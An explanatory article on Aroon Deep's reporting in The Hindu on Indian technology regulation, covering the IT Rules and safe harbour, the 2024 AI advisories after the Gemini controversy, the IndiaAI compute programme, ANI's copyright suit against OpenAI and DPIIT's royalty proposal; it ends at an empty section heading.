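# Aroon Deep's reporting in The Hindu on Indian AI regulation

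## Aroon Deep's career and the Indian rules behind the reporting

Aroon Deep is an Indian journalist who covers technology policy for The Hindu, an English-language daily based in Chennai. The beat includes online censorship, telecoms, data protection and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. India has no statute devoted to AI. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has dealt with it mainly through the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) and the rules for online platforms that the government issued under that Act in 2021 (the IT Rules), both of which predate current AI systems. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, described the approach similarly in The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026), but acknowledged that a separate law might now be due. Deep was reporting on the IT Rules in their first year, well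 before the ministry tried to extend them to AI models.

### From MediaNama to The Hindu

Deep's early work appeared at MediaNama, a news site on Indian technology policy, which ran twenty items under Deep's byline between 2 and 17 September 2021. They covered satellite broadband, a gambling bill in the state of Karnataka, the central bank's rule on stored card numbers, WhatsApp's encrypted backups and a fraud charge against an American data firm. Only four dealt directly with the IT Rules or with a platform's liability for what its users post. So Deep developed the specialism that matters most for the AI stories on a general policy beat, where reporters read regulators' papers and court filings most days.

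Deep next covered technology policy for Entrackr, a site about Indian start-ups. Its staff page listed online censorship, streaming businesses and telecom as Deep's earlier subjects. Deep then moved to The Hindu. In February 2026, the week before India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi, Deep moderated the newspaper's public conversation with Krishnan.

Deep's work at The Hindu takes several forms, which leave him very different amounts of room for judgement. Most sentences in a news report relay what a court, a ministry or a company spokesperson said. The reporter chooses what goes first and whom to call, and occasionally weighs an official claim. An explainer, a question-and-answer article on the background to a news event, leaves more room because the writer picks the questions and answers them. Writing one can also involve deciding whether to say that a disputed rule "requires"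 something or merely "says" it.

The line between the forms is not strict. MediaNama filed everything on its September 2021 lists under "News", yet the summary of Deep's piece on an Australian court ruling included a warning of "severe implications" for platform liability law everywhere, and the summary of another piece described a new Netflix payment feature as a possible unintended result of government policy. Such summaries are weak evidence of what Deep thinks because editors often write them.

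A moderated interview leaves the least room for a reporter's own views. LexisNexis' *Major opportunities for AI in jobs and governance* (2026) reproduces the February conversation with Krishnan. Four other journalists are named as asking questions; the remaining questions, presumably Deep's, are short and mostly factual ("What does regulation look like practically?"). In a more substantial one, the moderator pointed out that the ministry's new rules, which Krishnan had mentioned in passing, both required labels on AI-generated content and cut the time for takedowns of all content from 24–36 hours to two or three. Krishnan answered that, in the ministry's experience, most companies had never needed more than an hour or two. The next published question is about electronics manufacturing. Newspapers trim transcripts, so a challenge to Krishnan's claim may have been cut, and readers can't infer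 from its absence whether Deep accepted the claim.

The Hindu's unsigned editorials are a different thing again. They carry the newspaper's opinion and are no guide to Deep's.

### Safe harbour and the IT Rules

Under the IT Act, an intermediary is a service that carries or hosts other people's content, such as a social network, an internet provider or an online marketplace. At first, the Act protected only network service providers from liability for what passed through their systems. Conventus Law's *Evolution of intermediary liability in India* (2021) traces the pressure for wider protection to the prosecution of the chief executive of baazee.com, an auction website. Parliament then rewrote section 79 of the Act to cover intermediaries generally.

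Lawyers call the protection in section 79 safe harbour. A social network is not liable for a user's post so long as it did not initiate the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify what it contains. The company must also observe "due diligence", which the government defines by issuing rules. *Safe Harbour and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (2023) treats this arrangement, together with the separate rules on government blocking, as the core of platform regulation in the country. Because due diligence is defined by rules, the ministry can add a duty to the IT Rules without a new Act of Parliament, and any company that wants to keep its protection has to comply.

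Rule 3 sets out the duties of every intermediary. Each must publish its terms of use, appoint a grievance officer to handle complaints within fixed times, and remove unlawful content after a valid order. Rule 4 adds duties for social networks with more than 50 lakh (five million) registered users in India, a threshold also given in the study notes *Intermediary Rules 2021*. These companies must appoint a chief compliance officer who lives in India and can be prosecuted personally if the company neglects its due diligence, which gives the company a strong reason to comply with an order before disputing it.

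Rule 3(1)(b) is the list of what users may not post. It includes:

- obscene material, and material that invades another person's privacy
- content that harms children
- content that infringes copyright or other intellectual property
- impersonation
- misinformation that the user spreads knowingly
- threats to India's unity, security or public order
- anything that violates any law in force

At first, platforms only had to tell users about the list. Since October 2022, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to stop users from posting anything on it, and nobody has settled how much effort is reasonable. The list includes both crimes and false speech, which is not generally an offence in India. Sinha (2024), in *10 Years of Modi's Government*, objects that the IT Rules use vague terms that are not legal standards, which could chill speech, and let platforms remove content voluntarily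 "with impunity".

In 2023, the government amended the list to cover any statement about the central government's business that an official fact-check unit identified as false. The Supreme Court suspended the unit's appointment in March 2024, and the Bombay High Court struck the provision down later that year. Also in March 2024, MeitY relied on rule 3(1)(b) when it issued an advisory (a letter telling companies how to behave) about AI models.

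A platform can receive a takedown order from a court or a government agency. Under section 79(3)(b), a company loses its protection if it has "actual knowledge" of unlawful content, or receives a government notice about it, and fails to remove the content quickly. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court narrowed this by holding that a court order gives a company actual knowledge but a complaint from a member of the public does not. Sinha describes the ruling in one place as requiring a judicial order and in another as also letting authorised government agencies send orders. The IT Rules adopt the second reading, which matters in practice because an agency can write a notice in an afternoon, while a court order usually takes longer.

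The other route is section 69A, under which the government orders blocking directly. The Caravan's *Masters of Spin* quotes the grounds, which include India's sovereignty, the security of the state, foreign relations and public order. A company that refuses loses its protection and also commits an offence that carries up to seven years in prison. The government can also block content first and review the decision later. In the 2025 case that The Caravan describes, officials used an emergency order to take down the website of Vikatan, a magazine that had published a cartoon about the deportation of Indians from the United States. The magazine learned of the order only the next day.

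### A defamatory post, from complaint to liability

Suppose a customer falsely writes on a social network that a named builder bribes safety inspectors. The network did not write the post or choose its readers. If it has carried out its rule 3 duties, section 79 protects it, and the builder has a claim only against the customer.

The builder complains to the network's grievance officer, who must acknowledge the complaint and decide it within the time the IT Rules allow, but need not decide in the builder's favour. After *Shreya Singhal*, such a complaint does not give the network actual knowledge. Consistent with this, the ministry deleted "defamatory" from the list in rule 3(1)(b) in 2022 and said that courts should decide what is defamatory. The network may still delete the post under its own terms, and the IT Rules say that it does not lose its protection by doing so.

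The builder therefore gets a court order that identifies the post. The network then has a limited time from receiving the order to remove it. The 2021 rules allowed 36 hours, but the limit has been three hours since February 2026. A government agency could trigger the same deadline by sending a notice, because defamation is among the subjects on which the constitution lets the state restrict speech. Section 69A would not help the builder, because defamation is not one of its grounds. If the network removes the post in time, it keeps its protection, and the builder's case against the customer continues.

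If the network leaves the post up, it loses its section 79 safe harbour for that post, and rule 7 of the IT Rules exposes it to whatever penalties other laws provide. Defamation in India is both a civil wrong and a crime. The builder can now proceed against the company as well as the customer, but still has to prove defamation, and the company can still defend itself. It is less clear how far the loss of safe harbour extends. In July 2021 the ministry told the Delhi High Court that Twitter had forfeited its immunity by failing to appoint the officers that rule 4 requires, an argument that did not depend on any single post.

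A letter from the ministry can change what companies do even when its legal force is doubtful, mainly because a company loses almost nothing by deleting a lawful post but may face a trial for keeping an unlawful one.

### Twitter's hidden tweets and the Madras stay

Deep's best-known story from the MediaNama years is about such an order. On 24 April 2021, during India's second wave of COVID-19, Deep and Chunduru (2021) reported that Twitter had hidden 52 tweets from users in India at the government's request. Most of the tweets criticised the handling of the pandemic, and the people who posted them included a member of parliament, a West Bengal state minister, an actor and two filmmakers. DW, the German broadcaster, gave a lower count of more than 20 and reported that the request came under the IT Act. The Berkman Klein Center (2021), a research centre at Harvard University, wrote that almost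 every leading news organisation had quoted the MediaNama story. It named Deep as the author, though Aditya Chunduru shares the byline.

The story began when Deep noticed copies of orders sent to Twitter in the Lumen Database, a public archive of takedown notices. Twitter was then sending the archive copies of the orders it received. The two reporters checked the notices with the filmmaker Vinod Kapri and three other users, who confirmed that Twitter had written to them. The reporters also asked MeitY for comment but got no reply. Twitter said that when a post is illegal in one country but doesn't break Twitter's own rules, it may hide the post in that country only.

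Two days later the reporters added a statement that an anonymous ministry official had reportedly given to the news agency ANI. The official called the tweets "social media misuse" and said that removing them would prevent obstruction of the fight against the pandemic. Having read the tweets, Deep and Chunduru wrote that "this characterisation appears to be false". The article's descriptions support this well as a judgement about the tweets. One complained that medicine was hard to find in Varanasi, and another gave the daily case count beside a picture of a mass cremation. The judgement is weaker if applied to the government's purpose, which nobody can determine from the tweets. MediaNama also chose not to reproduce the tweets, so its Indian readers had to take much of this on trust.

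In the 2026 interview, Krishnan responded to worries about censorship by saying that government blocking amounts to less than 0.1% of what social media companies remove under their own guidelines. That figure doesn't measure the importance of what is blocked. The 52 tweets were a trivial share of Twitter's traffic, and many had hardly any engagement, but some were from elected politicians criticising the government in an emergency. Reporting of this kind also depends on somebody disclosing the orders. Twitter, now X, stopped sending its notices to Lumen in 2023, and according to SFLC.in's *Censorship by Uncertainty*, Kashmiri newsrooms whose accounts were withheld in March 2026 reportedly received no official explanation.

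Deep's other main subject in 2021 was whether the IT Rules were lawful. Besides duties for platforms, the rules contain a code of ethics for digital news publishers. Rule 9 enforces this code through three tiers of complaint handling, with government oversight at the top. The Bombay High Court suspended two parts of rule 9 that August. According to JURIST's *India court stays new technology rules for violating free speech* (2021), the court reasoned that the journalistic norms in the code were meant as moral sanctions, and that the government could not turn them into legal obligations through rules under an Act with a different purpose.

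The Madras High Court issued a similar order on 16 September. Business Insider India's *Madras High Court stays 2 sub-sections of the new IT Rules* (2021) lists the petitioners as the musician T.M. Krishna, an association of digital news publishers and the journalist Mukund Padmanabhan, a former editor of The Hindu. Their lawyer argued that the Bombay order should already have protected publishers across India, but that the central government was still sending them notices under rule 9. Newslaundry's *May rob media of its independence* (2021) reports that the judges suspended the same two parts "by way of abundant caution".

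The measured headline on Deep's report the next day was that the court had "temporarily" stayed "parts of the law". Eleven days earlier, MediaNama had published Deep's account of the government's side, based on the affidavit that the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting filed in the same court.

The two courts suspended only parts of the rules, and those parts concern news publishers. The Madras judges worried that the government might use the rules to coerce platforms, and they said that any action under rule 3 read with rule 7 would be subject to the outcome of the petitions. But they did not suspend rule 3, so the list in rule 3(1)(b) stayed in force. Other petitions attacked the platform rules, but the Supreme Court told the High Courts to stop hearing them while it considered the government's request to take all the cases together. MeitY was therefore free to keep building on rule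 3, as it did in the 2024 advisory and the 2026 amendments on labels and takedown times. In *From Safe Harbour to Command‑and‑Control*, Rathore (2026) reads a further draft of March 2026 as making the government's directions themselves the standard of compliance.

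## The March 2024 advisory on AI models and its withdrawal

MeitY began using rule 3(1)(b) against AI-made content a few months before it wrote to companies about AI models. On 17 November 2023, Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned the country about deepfakes. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister at MeitY, held two meetings with platforms over the next month, and on 26 December the ministry sent them an advisory. According to CRN India's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules*, a reprint of the official press release, the advisory told platforms to inform users at registration, every login and every upload of what rule 3(1)(b) forbids, and to warn them about criminal penalties. Chandrasekhar said that the companies had agreed to these steps and that the ministry would amend the rules if it had to.

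All of this concerned what people post. The next advisory came after a dispute over something a chatbot wrote.

### Gemini's answer about Modi

In February 2024, an X user posted replies from Gemini, Google's chatbot, to questions about whether certain politicians were fascists. Gemini said Modi had been accused of bringing in policies that some experts had described as fascist, and it mentioned the ruling party's Hindu nationalism and crackdown on dissent. It called the question complex and contested when asked about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and suggested a Google search when asked about Donald Trump. According to Scroll's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply* (2024), a Firstpost journalist called the chatbot "downright malicious" and asked the government to take note. Chandrasekhar replied on 23 February that the answer directly violated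 rule 3(1)(b) and several provisions of the criminal code.

Chandrasekhar did not explain how. The Wire, an Indian news site, pointed out that the rule concerns what users share, and that it is hard to see how a chatbot breaks it by reporting an accusation. The Wire's opening line, however, overstates Gemini's reply by saying it answered "yes". Pranesh Prakash, a technology policy expert, objected on X that language models are not deterministic, so the same question can get opposite answers at different times. That makes one set of screenshots poor evidence of bias, though a difference that persisted over many attempts would still need explaining.

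Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* records Google's defence that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics. Chandrasekhar, the minister, rejected this, saying that being under trial and unreliable was no excuse to escape prosecution, according to ThePrint's *Govt asks AI platforms to seek approval for deploying under-trial AI*, a 2 March report from the news agency PTI. MeitY had by then issued an advisory about "unreliable" AI models, and the shared word suggests that officials wrote it with Google's defence in mind.

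### The letter of 1 March

The most disputed clause of MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) dealt with "under-testing / unreliable" AI. Companies could offer such models to users on the "Indian Internet" only with the government's explicit permission, and only after labelling the output as possibly wrong. The ministry also told all intermediaries and platforms to:

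- stop users from sharing content forbidden by rule 3(1)(b) through AI models on their services
- permit no bias, discrimination or threat to the integrity of elections, which were due to begin on 19 April
- put a label or permanent metadata on any synthetic content that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake, so that somebody could trace it
- report within 15 days on what they had done

MeitY did not define "unreliable" or specify a test that models had to pass, a procedure for applying for permission or a time limit for answering applications. IPRMENTLAW (2024), a site on media and intellectual property law, later observed that no AI company can guarantee that its technology is fully reliable. On that reading, the permission clause covered every chatbot in India.

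The legal tone of the letter is mixed. The ministry "advised" companies to comply, said they "must" have permission, and at the end "requested" compliance with immediate effect. Its warning about prosecution applied to breaches of the IT Act and the IT Rules, which are binding anyway. PTI reported the warning as "Non-compliance with provisions would result in penal consequences", without identifying the provisions. Anyone who relied on the PTI report would have thought that MeitY was threatening to prosecute companies for ignoring the letter itself. Few could check the letter, because the ministry had not published it, according to TechCrunch, as cited by The Wire.

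Founders criticised the advisory. Pratik Desai, whose start-up Kisan AI was training a low-cost model to detect crop pests and diseases, called it "terrible and demotivating". Bindu Reddy, who runs the American company Abacus.AI, complained that even a small open-source model would now need approval, and predicted that the paperwork would favour monopolies.

On 4 March, Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the permission requirement applied only to large platforms and not to start-ups. In another post, he described permission, labels and user consent as an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, pointed out that the IT Act and the IT Rules do not define "platform", so nobody could be sure who was exempt. Sinha also found it unclear what power let the government offer extra protection if the advisory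 only restated existing law, or why start-ups should go without that protection. A further weakness of the insurance argument is that Section 79 does not make government approval of a product a condition of safe harbour, so a company with a permit could still have lost in court.

### Deep's explainer of 9 March

The Hindu published Deep's *Why has the government issued an AI advisory?* (2024) eight days after the letter and six days before MeitY replaced it. The explainer quotes a minister, three legal experts and two founders, and much of it is about whether the letter was advice or a mandate.

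Prakash, a legal expert, called the advisory "legally unsound". Sinha had made that argument most fully three days earlier. An advisory can tell the public what the law already requires, but it has no statutory force, and MeitY cited no provision that let it demand approval in advance. This objection is strong against the permission clause but weaker against the parts of the advisory that repeated duties under rule 3.

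Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer, compared AI to aviation. Flying became safer largely because investigators studied crashes and shared what they learned, which is a reason to let people use AI models and examine the failures. But regulators also certify aircraft before they carry passengers, which is rather close to what MeitY wanted. Chandrasekhar had used a similar comparison for the opposite purpose, telling reporters that nobody releases cars or microprocessors without rigorous checks.

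In the piece, Atul Mehra argued that local developers could gain from the advisory, though most Indian founders quoted elsewhere thought the reverse. The disagreement is about who would have had to apply for permission. If only large platforms needed it, Google and OpenAI would have faced delays that small Indian companies avoided. A requirement that applied to everyone would have been hardest on companies without a legal department. In early March, the only support for limiting the requirement to large platforms was a minister's post on X, while the letter itself was addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms".

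Deep makes three judgements without attributing them to anyone. One is that the advisory broke with the government's earlier policy on AI. This is right about the permission requirement, since in December MeitY had asked platforms to inform their users, not to wait for approval. The Wire also noted a shift from the government's enthusiasm for AI. The method was less new, as this was at least the third advisory in about four months to rest on rule 3(1)(b). Regulation of some kind was also already coming, because on 20 February, three days before the minister's post about Gemini, Chandrasekhar had said that a first draft of AI regulations would be ready by June or July.

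Deep also writes that wide testing is how such models improve. This fairly describes how companies develop chatbots, and Prakash's point about varying answers supports it, because an official who tried a model for an afternoon would see only a small sample of what it might write. But the testing may not have to involve the public, since a company can learn a lot from a few thousand volunteers who know they are using an experimental product. Deep's point is therefore a stronger argument against a slow permit system than against labels, which leave a company free to release its model.

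The most important of the three judgements is that the government had not explained in detail how IT law applies to automated systems.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is a user's content

In the earlier example, a customer falsely accused a builder of bribing safety inspectors. Even if no customer had written anything, a chatbot could make up the same accusation when someone asks whether the builder is trustworthy.

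Safe harbour covers only other people's content. A user asked the question, but the company's own system wrote the accusation. So the company probably can't rely on section 79, and the builder can sue it directly. If the user then posts a screenshot on a social network, the network has its usual safe harbour, because the screenshot is a user's post.

The company could reply that the user started the exchange and the model responded automatically, much as a word processor does. This is persuasive if the user asked for a paragraph accusing the builder of bribery, but much less so if the user asked an open question. IPRMENTLAW asked whether an AI company breaks the rules when a user types an unlawful prompt, which the company can't fully control.

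Chandrasekhar's original charge depended on whether Google was an intermediary for Gemini's answers, because Rule 3(1)(b) binds only intermediaries. If Google was one, it had to make reasonable efforts to stop unlawful content, but it could also claim safe harbour. Otherwise, the rule did not apply to the answer about Modi, and the minister needed some other law. Chandrasekhar did not indicate in his post which view the ministry took, so Deep's criticism was well founded.

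In May 2026, the Calcutta High Court considered a claim by IndiaMart, an online marketplace, that ChatGPT was unfairly leaving out its links. IndiaMart argued that OpenAI was an intermediary with duties under the IT Rules. According to JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026), the judge provisionally disagreed because a search engine points to existing pages, while ChatGPT generates new text, which makes it an "originator" under the IT Act. The Act's definition of an originator excludes intermediaries. SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India’s IT Act?* reports that the judge called the question "complicated and vexed" and left it for trial, with expert evidence.

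The government has not settled whether chatbots count as intermediaries either. When the opposition MP Manish Tewari asked in July 2026, the minister Jitin Prasada answered that it depends on the service and what it does (Outlook India, 2026). That may be legally correct, but a company still can't tell from it whether its chatbot has safe harbour.

### The replacement of 15 March

MeitY issued a new advisory on the evening of Friday, 15 March, the day before the companies' status reports were due. It replaced the letter of 1 March. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) notes that the new advisory did not change the December advisory.

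| | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Needed for under-tested or unreliable models | No longer needed |
| Status report | Due within 15 days | No longer needed |
| Warning about unreliable output | Needed, possibly through a consent pop-up | Needed, through a pop-up or an equivalent |
| Bias and elections | No bias, discrimination or threat to elections | Same |
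| Possible deepfakes | Label or metadata that could identify the tool, the user or the first creator | Label or metadata that identifies the tool, and whoever later alters the content |
| Unlawful content | Rule 3(1)(b) and the IT Act | Rule 3(1)(b), the IT Act and other laws |

The ministry dropped the permit requirement but kept nearly everything else. It also softened its language on under-tested models. In the wording reproduced by Inc42, a site about Indian start-ups, these models "should" reach users only after labelling, while the first letter used "must". The start-up exemption seems to have appeared only on X, since IPRMENTLAW reports that all intermediaries were to follow the new text.

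IAPP (2024), a professional body for privacy specialists, wrote that the second advisory widened the consequences of non-compliance by exposing companies and users to prosecution under the IT Act and other criminal laws. That is doubtful, because MeitY had already mentioned companies, users and both kinds of law on 1 March.

The Hindu reported the reversal on 17 March. It is unconfirmed whether Deep wrote that story, so its choice of sources can't be attributed to him. Rohit Kumar, a public policy specialist, welcomed the change. Apar Gupta, a lawyer who works on digital rights, objected that MeitY has no power to issue advisories. On 4 March, Gupta had asked Chandrasekhar on X which law the first advisory was based on.

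These two reactions are compatible. The second advisory dropped the permit requirement, the heaviest burden on companies, which is a good reason to welcome it. But Gupta's objection applies equally to both advisories. No rule then required companies to label AI-generated content, and the ministry did not make binding labelling rules until February 2026.

The Hindu's coverage mostly compares well with that of other outlets. Outlook Business' *Govt Removes Permit Requirement For Untested AI Models; Calls For Labelling Content* (2024) quotes more of the new text, including the clause on altered metadata, but has no outside comment and does not mention that the government had dropped the status report requirement. A reader would assume that labelling was a settled legal duty. PTI's report of 2 March also gave only the government's side, presenting the minister's case at length. Deep's explainer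 added critics' views a week later. Sinha's article is better on the law than either, and compares the episode with a draft encryption policy that the government published in 2015 and withdrew within a month. But it has no view like Mehra's that some Indian companies might benefit.

### The legal force of an advisory

Gupta's claim goes further than Sinha's. Sinha accepts that a ministry may use an advisory to clarify the law, and denies only that it can use one to create new duties. Sinha's claim is easier to defend, because a ministry hardly needs a special power to explain existing rules but does need one to add a requirement, such as a permit or a label.

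Officials have described the force of these advisories in different ways. In February 2024, the government told the upper house of Parliament in a written answer (Rajya Sabha, 2024) that MeitY had "directed" platforms, through the December advisory, to carry out their due diligence, and that failing to do so would break the IT Rules. This could mean that ignoring the advisory breaks the rules or, trivially, that ignoring the rules does. After the March advisories, MeitY officials said that the text was guidance and not a regulatory framework, according to IPRMENTLAW.

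The ministry's later conduct supports the critics. In March 2026, it proposed a rule that would require intermediaries to follow its advisories, guidelines and similar documents as part of their due diligence. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) points out that no existing rule tied safe harbour to advisories, so platforms could contest or delay acting on them. MeitY called the change "clarificatory", but it also said it wanted to make its directions easier to enforce, which would be unnecessary if they were already binding.

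Under the draft, each direction would have to identify its legal basis and be consistent with the IT Act. The permit clause of 1 March 2024 would probably have failed the first requirement, because MeitY cited no power to demand approval. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, still objects in ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms’ compliance with advisories, SOPs* that the ministry would gain a sweeping power to bind companies through documents not grounded in law.

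In August 2026, an official said that the ministry might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The advisories continue. The one described in Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026), published on 2 December, calls on platforms to show users the government notices that led to action against their posts. Many critics of the 2024 letters would want platforms to do that. But unless a binding rule supports the advisory, users have no obvious way to make a platform follow it.

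## Public computing, copyright, personal data and the 2025 governance guidelines

In March 2024, while MeitY was imposing and then dropping a permit requirement for AI models, the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission. The programme, worth about ₹10,372 crore (roughly $1.25 billion), pays for computing, datasets and Indian models. For most of the next two years, the government promoted AI and relied on existing laws to deal with its risks.

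Deep hosted a podcast discussion about the plan for an Indian language model. The Hindu also ran reports on the copyright proposals and the governance guidelines, but the copies on other websites carry no byline, so their author is unconfirmed.

### The debate over an Indian model

The podcast was *Should India build a sovereign, foundational AI model?*, a 25-minute episode of The Hindu's *Parley* series dated 6 February 2025. A foundation model is a large model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that companies can adapt to many tasks. A week before the episode, the government had announced that the IndiaAI Mission would support Indian foundation models.

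The episode's introduction traces the debate to a 2023 visit by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. An investor asked him whether a small Indian team with $10 million could build a serious competitor. Altman called this "totally hopeless" but added that it was the founders' job to try anyway.

Deep's guests were Pranesh Prakash and Tanuj Bhojwani. Prakash, who had called the March 2024 advisory legally unsound in Deep's explainer, co-founded the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation. Bhojwani had worked on Aadhaar, the national identity system, and UPI, the payment system that most Indian banks share. Aadhaar and UPI are the obvious precedents for a state-backed model, but not very close ones. A payment system becomes more useful as more people join it, while a language model can fall behind its rivals within months and then needs another expensive training run.

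The introduction presents the choice as sovereignty and national pride against financial constraints, but leaves out the cheaper option of adapting a foreign model whose weights anyone can download. Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, did this in May 2025 with a model from the French company Mistral. Adaptation may be enough for a business that needs good Hindi or Tamil, but it does less for a government worried about losing access to future foreign models. Such a government might reasonably pay for an Indian model even if the model never makes a profit.

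### Subsidised chips and the selection of Sarvam

AI companies train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Under the IndiaAI Mission, cloud companies bid for a place on an approved list and offer GPU time at agreed prices. Start-ups, researchers and universities apply to use it. The government normally pays 40% of the cost, but it pays the full cost for companies that train foundation models, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

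The IndiaAI Mission's original target was 10,000 GPUs. On 30 May 2025, the government announced in the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) that national capacity had passed 34,000, but this figure counted chips that the programme had approved. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reported that cloud companies had installed only about 17,300 by mid-June. A start-up that read the May announcement could have expected about twice as much computing capacity as existed.

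The official GPU total reached 38,000 in October 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025). In July 2026, Business Standard (2026) still put it at just over 38,000, and the price at about ₹65 per GPU-hour. These totals don't show how many of the chips are in use, which would better measure whether the subsidy works. For comparison, the American company xAI put about 100,000 GPUs into a single cluster in 2024.

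Sarvam was the first company the government chose to build an Indian language model. It was selected over 66 other applicants in April 2025 and promised 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. That equals almost a quarter of all the GPUs installed that June. The government had picked 12 organisations by February 2026, and the Press Information Bureau valued Sarvam's support at about ₹246.7 crore. Running 4,096 chips continuously for six months takes about 18 million GPU-hours. If all the support paid for chips, it amounted to roughly ₹138 per GPU-hour, about twice what a typical user of the programme now pays.

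Sarvam released two models that month, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and said it had trained both from scratch. So the programme has shown that an Indian company can train a fairly large model with public help. Getting Indian businesses to choose such models over foreign ones is harder, and free chips don't guarantee that they will.

### ANI's suit against OpenAI

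The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 for using its articles to train ChatGPT without permission. ANI also alleged that ChatGPT had attributed invented stories to it, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. OpenAI replied that "fair use and related principles" protect its use of publicly available data.

Under the American doctrine of fair use, a court can excuse almost any kind of copying if it is fair. Section 52(1)(a) of India's Copyright Act, 1957 is narrower, permitting "fair dealing" only for private or personal use, including research; for criticism or review; and for reporting current events. OpenAI therefore had to argue that training a commercial product fell under one of these purposes.

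On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal refused ANI an interim injunction that would have restrained OpenAI until the trial. SCC Online's *Delhi HC's Threefold Test for AI Training* reports the judge's preliminary view that storing ANI's articles for training was fair and was "private or personal use, including research". The judge also found no substantial similarity between ChatGPT's answers and ANI's articles. ANI had not shown that the model memorised its work or that OpenAI had harmed its market, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI vs ANI* (2026).

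The reading of "private or personal use" can be challenged because OpenAI sells subscriptions to the product that results from the training, which is very different from a student photocopying a chapter. But section 52(1)(a) does not expressly exclude commercial research, and nobody outside the company reads the stored copies. The findings about memorisation and harm are narrower because they depend on what ANI could prove before trial. Another publisher with stronger evidence might do better.

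OpenAI had also blocked its web crawlers from collecting ANI's content. The court had earlier treated this as a sign that ANI faced no immediate harm, according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd V. OpenAI OPCO LLC* (2025). Blocking crawlers helps prevent future copying but does little about past copying, because it removes nothing from a model already trained on the articles. Conventus Law's *Delhi High Court refuses interim injunction in landmark AI copyright dispute* notes that substantive questions remain for trial.

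The Hindu has an interest in the outcome of ANI's copyright case against OpenAI. It belongs to the Digital News Publishers Association, which intervened in the case and warned that ChatGPT threatened the survival of the news industry, according to *Delhi High Court Hears ANI vs OpenAI Copyright Case* (2025). The Hindu also buys video from ANI. It disclosed its membership of the association in its report of 8 December 2025 and its purchases from ANI in its report of 11 December. The 8 December report says that the association "has sued" OpenAI, although ANI brought the suit and the court allowed interveners to argue only about the law.

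### DPIIT's plan for compulsory royalties

While the case was pending, DPIIT, the department responsible for copyright policy, proposed to change the law. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper by an expert committee, sets out a compulsory licence that would work as follows:

1. An AI developer may train on any copyrighted work that it can lawfully access. It need not ask, and the owner can't refuse.
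2. Once the developer earns money from the model, it pays a share of its revenue to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training.
3. A committee appointed by the government sets the rate, which the parties can challenge in court.
4. The collective divides the money among copyright owners, including those who belong to no copyright society.

Companies that have already trained and sold models would owe royalties too, as BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* notes.

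The Hindu's *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025), whose authorship is unconfirmed, compares the proposed licence to the one that lets Indian radio stations play any song for a fixed fee. The comparison explains the payment well, but a radio station knows which songs it played, so payments can be based on plays. Nobody can easily measure how much one article contributed to a chatbot's answers, so the collective would have to rely on substitutes such as web traffic and a publisher's reputation. That could favour large publishers over a small one whose reporting was more original. The article also describes the plan as "blessing all access provided a fee is paid", which overstates it, because the licence would cover only works that the developer had accessed lawfully.

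Nasscom, the technology industry's trade body, sat on the committee and dissented. It called forced royalties a "tax on innovation" and wanted owners to be able to withhold their work from training instead. The committee replied that small creators may lack the means to enforce a refusal. This is a fair point about a freelance photographer, but a weaker reason to deny the choice to a newspaper that already controls access through a paywall. The article predicts that some publishers will resist a flat fee for content they consider unusually valuable.

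The fiercest technical dispute is over who must prove whether a work was used. In The Hindu's *Copyright Act likely to be amended to address AI issues* (2025), an unnamed AI company said the plan would make developers prove that they had not used a work, which it called "technically infeasible" because its models are probabilistic. This objection is only partly convincing, because a developer can keep a record of its training data even though a model's output may be unpredictable. Proof is difficult mainly because copies of an article spread across the web, so a developer may have collected the text without ever visiting the publisher's site. Leaving the burden of proof with publishers is also a problem, since they can't inspect the training data.

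Himani Pande, a senior DPIIT official, told reporters on 11 December 2025 that the government would probably amend the Copyright Act within three years. A second paper, on who owns AI-generated works, was due in about two months. The Hindu also published an apparent editorial that day, headlined "AI must pay", which Vision IAS's *AI must pay* (2025) summarises for civil service candidates. The newspaper would itself stand to receive royalties, which neither of the two news reports mentions.

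The court's ruling has since made it harder to persuade AI companies to accept the plan. DPIIT's committee had concluded that commercial training probably falls outside the exceptions in section 52, according to Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India*. If so, developers need a licence, and a compulsory one spares them thousands of negotiations. But under Justice Bansal's provisional view, they may already be allowed to train without paying the royalty DPIIT proposes. The ruling interprets only the present Act, so Parliament can still impose a royalty by changing the law.

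### Personal data in training sets

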